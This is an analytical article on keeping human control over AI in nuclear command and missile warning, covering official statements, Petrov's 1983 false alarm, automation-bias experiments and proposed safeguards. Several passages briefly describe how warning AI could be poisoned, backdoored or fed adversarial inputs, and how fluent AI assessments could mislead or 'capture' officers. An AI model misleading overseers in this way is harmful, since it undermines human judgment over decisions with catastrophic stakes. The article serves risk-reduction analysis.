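Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on military AI. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," he said, adding that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge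 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Taken at face value, the agreement Bessent described goes further than Lima because it also covers conventional war. But its requirement is weaker, since "involved" means less than "in control", and Bessent's phrasing has the machine making the decision while people take part. It is also limited to "major" actions, which leaves out smaller ones that could start a nuclear crisis, such as an automated strike on a radar or a satellite. The description is one official's summary in a television interview, and Bessent runs neither the armed forces nor diplomacy. If the agreement exists only in that form, there is nothing for the Chinese military to implement or for the next US administration to inherit.

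| Statement | What must stay human | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Draft political declaration, February 2023 | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | US proposal; sentence absent from the final text |
| US framework, October 2024 | The same actions | Binding on federal agencies until a president withdraws it |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement by the United States and China |
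| Section 1638, December 2024 | "Positive human actions" in executing a president's decision | US law, with no enforcement clause |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility" and control of weapons systems | China's own declaration |
| US treaty report, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Policy of the current administration |
| Russian treaty report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgment | Russia's own declaration |
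| Bessent's account, November 2026 | Involvement in military decisions; no autonomy for "major" actions | Spoken remarks by one US official |

The Shenzhen meetings produced one written document on nuclear risk, a "peace declaration" that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued on November 19 at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. It includes the line quoted in the headline of Outlook India's *'Nuclear War Must Never Be Fought'* (2026) and a commitment to dialogue on nuclear risk. EconoTimes' *Xi, Putin and Trump Hold First Trilateral Summit, Issue Peace Declaration* (2026) notes that there is no timetable for any of this. If the talks happen, they would be an obvious place for the three governments to compare what each means by human control. Two months before the summit, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) observed that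 the nuclear powers had not yet held sustained discussions on how to put the principle into practice.

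## What human control requires when AI informs the decision

STRATCOM has been clearer about which decisions it will not let AI make than about how people will check the AI's work. In August 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told reporters that US strategic forces prohibit using AI to authorize nuclear operations, according to The Washington Times (2024). Cotton wanted to use AI to analyze large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data.

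That October, in the *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (2024), Cotton said STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex, time-sensitive situations. He said AI could inform leaders faster, but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." He also called for research into cascading effects of AI models, unexpected behavior, and the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decision-making. The last request implies that AI could influence a nuclear decision even if no one had assigned it a role.

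A month later Cotton gave an example, which TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes. If a president asked how to carry out some course of action, Cotton would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than a couple of hours. At a 2025 panel that TWZ also covered, Air Force and Space Force officers proposed more tasks for AI. Major General Ty Neuman wanted it to find the fastest and safest route for a launch order through a network that an enemy may have partly compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose suggested using it to predict equipment failures.

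Before taking over STRATCOM in late 2025, Admiral Richard Correll promised in written answers to the Senate to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for NC3. His answers on NC3 and missile warning did not mention AI. By March 2026 the command was calling AI "integral" to its mission. At the command's 2026 symposium, Correll listed integrating AI and autonomous systems as part of the Pentagon's modernization work, Salem reported in *STRATCOM*.

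Officials have disclosed much less about the AI systems already in use. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects related to missile warning. In 2024, the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, states that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI.

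These statements suggest that machine learning helps filter sensor data somewhere in the warning network, but none of them shows that a language model drafts attack assessments or ranks strike options. US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses the data, while STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. A STRATCOM promise about its own tools may therefore not cover the software that first labels a signal.

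### Who gets the time that AI saves

Supporters of AI in warning systems argue mainly that it would give people more time. Agahi points out that satellites and radars collect more data than analysts can read in a crisis. A program that sorts the data in seconds would leave people more of a missile's half-hour flight to think. The FAS memo also lists extra time for decision-makers as one of AI's stabilizing effects.

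Critics doubt that the president would get those minutes. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI could speed up decisions until people have to rely on it to keep up. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once led the Pentagon's AI center, lists faster decision cycles among the risks that may matter more than giving AI direct authority over the weapons.

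Supporters can fairly argue that slow analysis also uses up the president's time, and that a faster assessment obliges nobody to fire sooner. If software cuts an assessment from three minutes to one, the emergency conference can start two minutes earlier. But neither Cotton nor Correll has publicly said that those minutes would be reserved for deliberation. Cotton's example of planners needing two hours to prepare an option also shows a drawback of speed, because the president can use those two hours to reconsider.

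### Recognizing an attack that has never happened

The other argument for AI is accuracy. Besides matching heat signatures against past launches, a program could detect when a strange reading comes from a failing sensor. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past false alarms, so this use could be especially valuable. Better pattern recognition could also catch a faint launch that a fixed threshold would miss.

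Training data is a problem because nobody has ever carried out a large nuclear attack. Developers would have to train a model partly on synthetic data, meaning artificial records of simulated events. From that data, the model would learn what the simulation's designers expected an attack to look like. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a Nuclear Threat Initiative study, reports one expert's plea for great care in developing and validating synthetic data.

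Supporters can reply that real missile tests and space launches provide plenty of data on what a launch looks like. This is a good answer for detection but a weaker one for assessment. Agahi makes the same distinction, saying that AI may detect launches well but still lack the political and military context to tell whether one is a threat.

An example with invented numbers shows how much that context matters. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system that never misses an attack raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once every 270 years. False alarms would outnumber real ones ten to one, so an alarm on an ordinary day would have only about a 9 percent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, if the chance of attack that day were one in a thousand, an alarm based on identical sensor data would be about 99 percent likely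 to be real. Whoever sets the starting estimate, whether an officer or a programmer, therefore largely determines how likely the alarm is judged to be real.

The FAS memo lists further ways a model can fail. Generative AI can present false content with confidence. An attacker can poison the training data, hide a backdoor in the code, or feed a working system inputs designed to cause errors, and the opacity of large models can hide any of this. Neuman gave corrupted data as the reason to keep a human in the loop. But he also said that with corrupted data "we have no way" of determining whether the output is sound. A person who sees only the output can't determine that either.

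Shaw and colleagues discuss a technical answer, a "multi-model rule" under which several distinct models vote on a warning. If three models each err once in 100 cases, and their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong together only about three times in 10,000. But models trained on the same simulated attacks, or reading the same compromised sensor feed, could all fail at once, in which case the vote adds little.

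Critics tend to overlook supporters' reply that people and older software also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is between the current system with and without AI. The Pentagon has not published the test results needed for that comparison.

### What Stanislav Petrov had to go on

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov could not order a launch. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

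Petrov was not certain, and later put the odds at about even. But he had several reasons for doubt, and an AI-generated assessment could weaken each of them.

| Petrov's reason for doubt | How an AI assessment could weaken it | What the officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Five missiles were too few for a first strike | The program supplies a plausible reason for a small attack, such as a strike on command posts | The explanations the program rejected, and how close they came |
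| The system was new, and he knew it had flaws | The program has an excellent test record, mostly on simulated attacks | Its error record on unusual cases, and a sign when the current case is unlike its training data |
| Staff watching the satellite images saw no missile | One combined confidence score hides the disagreement | Each sensor's reading on its own |
| Ground radar had not confirmed the launches | The same program processes the radar data | A radar report that reaches the officer by another route |

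The problem in the first row is the hardest to fix. Petrov compared the warning with his own idea of how a nuclear war would begin. A system that can explain its conclusion in fluent prose could supply a different idea just when the officer needs an independent one. Shanahan calls this kind of danger "epistemic capture" and considers it more insidious than automation bias. A captured officer may no longer have a separate view to check the machine's answer against.

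Petrov's reasoning could also have failed. If the United States had planned a small surprise strike on Soviet leaders, it might have launched about five missiles. A good program might have done better than Petrov by noticing that the sun, the clouds and the satellite were in line. Soviet engineers made a simpler fix by having the system check its reports against a satellite in a different orbit.

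An officer also needs time to look at the evidence and permission to disagree with the machine. If the rules require a written justification for rejecting the machine's assessment but none for accepting it, most officers under a two-minute deadline will accept it. Petrov's superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him for not keeping his log during the alarm, which gives other officers little incentive to act as he did.

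### How people treat a machine's advice

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's study grew out of its science advisers' concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" if technology makes the human's information unreliable. Shaw and colleagues asked 32 senior experts in nuclear security and technology six questions. Several feared that an adversary could attack the president's information through deepfakes, poisoned data or strikes on sensors, leading to "good decisions based on bad information." One worried that AI could produce briefing papers so polished that a president would assume experienced staff had already weighed the contents. Interviewees also often named more reliable warning as a benefit of new technology.

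The study gives a good account of what could go wrong, but it does not measure how likely any of it is, since the researchers ran no tests, sought no consensus, and often describe support for a view only as "several" or "multiple" interviewees.

Experiments give firmer evidence on the narrower question of trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and the adviser's described competence also affected how much people relied on the advice. For a warning center, this suggests that a short introductory course could do harm by making officers comfortable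 with AI before they understand how it fails. The participants were members of the public, though, with no military training and nothing at stake.

An older experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a simulated flight task, which is closer to a warning officer's job. People with a reliable but imperfect automated aid monitored their instruments worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Giving an officer access to the raw data therefore helps only if the officer looks at it.

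Leaders may also give up human control on purpose. In 2025 Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz reported survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that nuclear threats backed by an automated launch system could seem more credible than other threats and make people more willing to back down. Survey answers about a hypothetical crisis are weak evidence about real governments, but they give a reason to worry about pledges of human control that nobody can verify, because a leader might gain something by openly breaking one.

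Evidence from actual operations comes from outside NC3. In September 2026 CNN reported on false intelligence that AI had produced, but that case gives no error rate for missile warning. Agahi cites the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people on February 28, 2026, as an example of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequate checks. Press reports blame outdated intelligence and ignored warnings as well as over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the cause is not settled.

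Such cases matter for nuclear decisions because the same intelligence can reach the people involved in them. An officer who has read that an enemy is preparing to attack will interpret an ambiguous heat signal differently. In the earlier arithmetic, a false report of this kind could raise the starting estimate from one in a million toward one in a thousand without affecting the warning system.

### What the proposed remedies would change

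The FAS memo proposes a standard risk assessment for every use of AI in NC3 and in the upkeep of warheads. Testers would measure how often a model invents content under realistic conditions, attack it to see how it and its operators respond, and watch operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. STRATCOM, the NNSA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the standard. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it with STRATCOM. The Defense and Energy Departments coordinate the arsenal through the Nuclear Weapons Council, and that office and DARPA would also join the council or one of its subcommittees.

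The tests with tired operators are the best part of the plan, because they measure the person and the machine together. They would also require many people who are in short supply. Testers need security clearances and secret data, and each exercise takes trained officers away from their posts. STRATCOM's center for overseeing NC3 had recently "streamlined" its organization, according to Correll's answers to the Senate, so it may have few people to spare. Passing the tests would also prove less than it appears to, because no test can include every situation that a real war would produce, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that some risks are inherent in machine learning.

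NTI proposes fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems for anything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Congress ordered one in the same defense authorization act that created the strategic posture commission. A fail-safe review can follow a signal from the satellite to the president, and so find a fault that arises between two systems that each passed their own tests. NTI wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct these reviews, which would require giving outsiders access to some of a government's most closely held secrets. A supplier may update a model several times between reviews, so the findings would soon be out of date unless major updates triggered another review.

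Requiring independent confirmation without AI would help an officer in Petrov's position more. The existing two-source check loses some of its value if one AI program processes both sources. A stricter rule would keep at least one path from sensor to officer free of AI. In the ordinary-day example, if a second, independent source with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand confirmed the first alarm, the chance of a real attack would rise from 9 percent to about 99 percent. If the second source shared the first one's fault, its confirmation would barely raise the chance above 9 percent.

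This protection costs money and may take extra minutes. The military would have to maintain older or simpler software alongside the new, and keep training people to read its output. It would also need a rule for when the second source is missing, because an enemy might destroy a radar to prevent confirmation. Treating a lack of confirmation as "no attack" risks missing a real one, but waiving the need for confirmation in a crisis removes the protection when false alarms are most dangerous. The least bad answer is probably to tell the president plainly that the warning is unconfirmed, and to keep forces that can survive an attack if the president waits.

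Defining "critical" actions would cost the least money, though it might cause the most argument. Officials would have to go through some 250 systems and decide where an error could change what the president is told. By that test, a filter that discards faint signals is critical. Officials might require a complete log, regular sampling by analysts, and a human's approval before anyone changes the filter's threshold. The requirement that a human approve each judgment would apply later, when an officer declares an attack real. The detailed list would have to stay secret because it would show an enemy which systems to attack, but the government could publish the test.

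A published test would also give other governments something to discuss. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announces a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept, on the view that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear or AI issues. Neither country would let the other inspect its warning software, but they could more easily exchange written rules on what an officer must see, and what must be confirmed without AI, before telling a leader that missiles are on the way.
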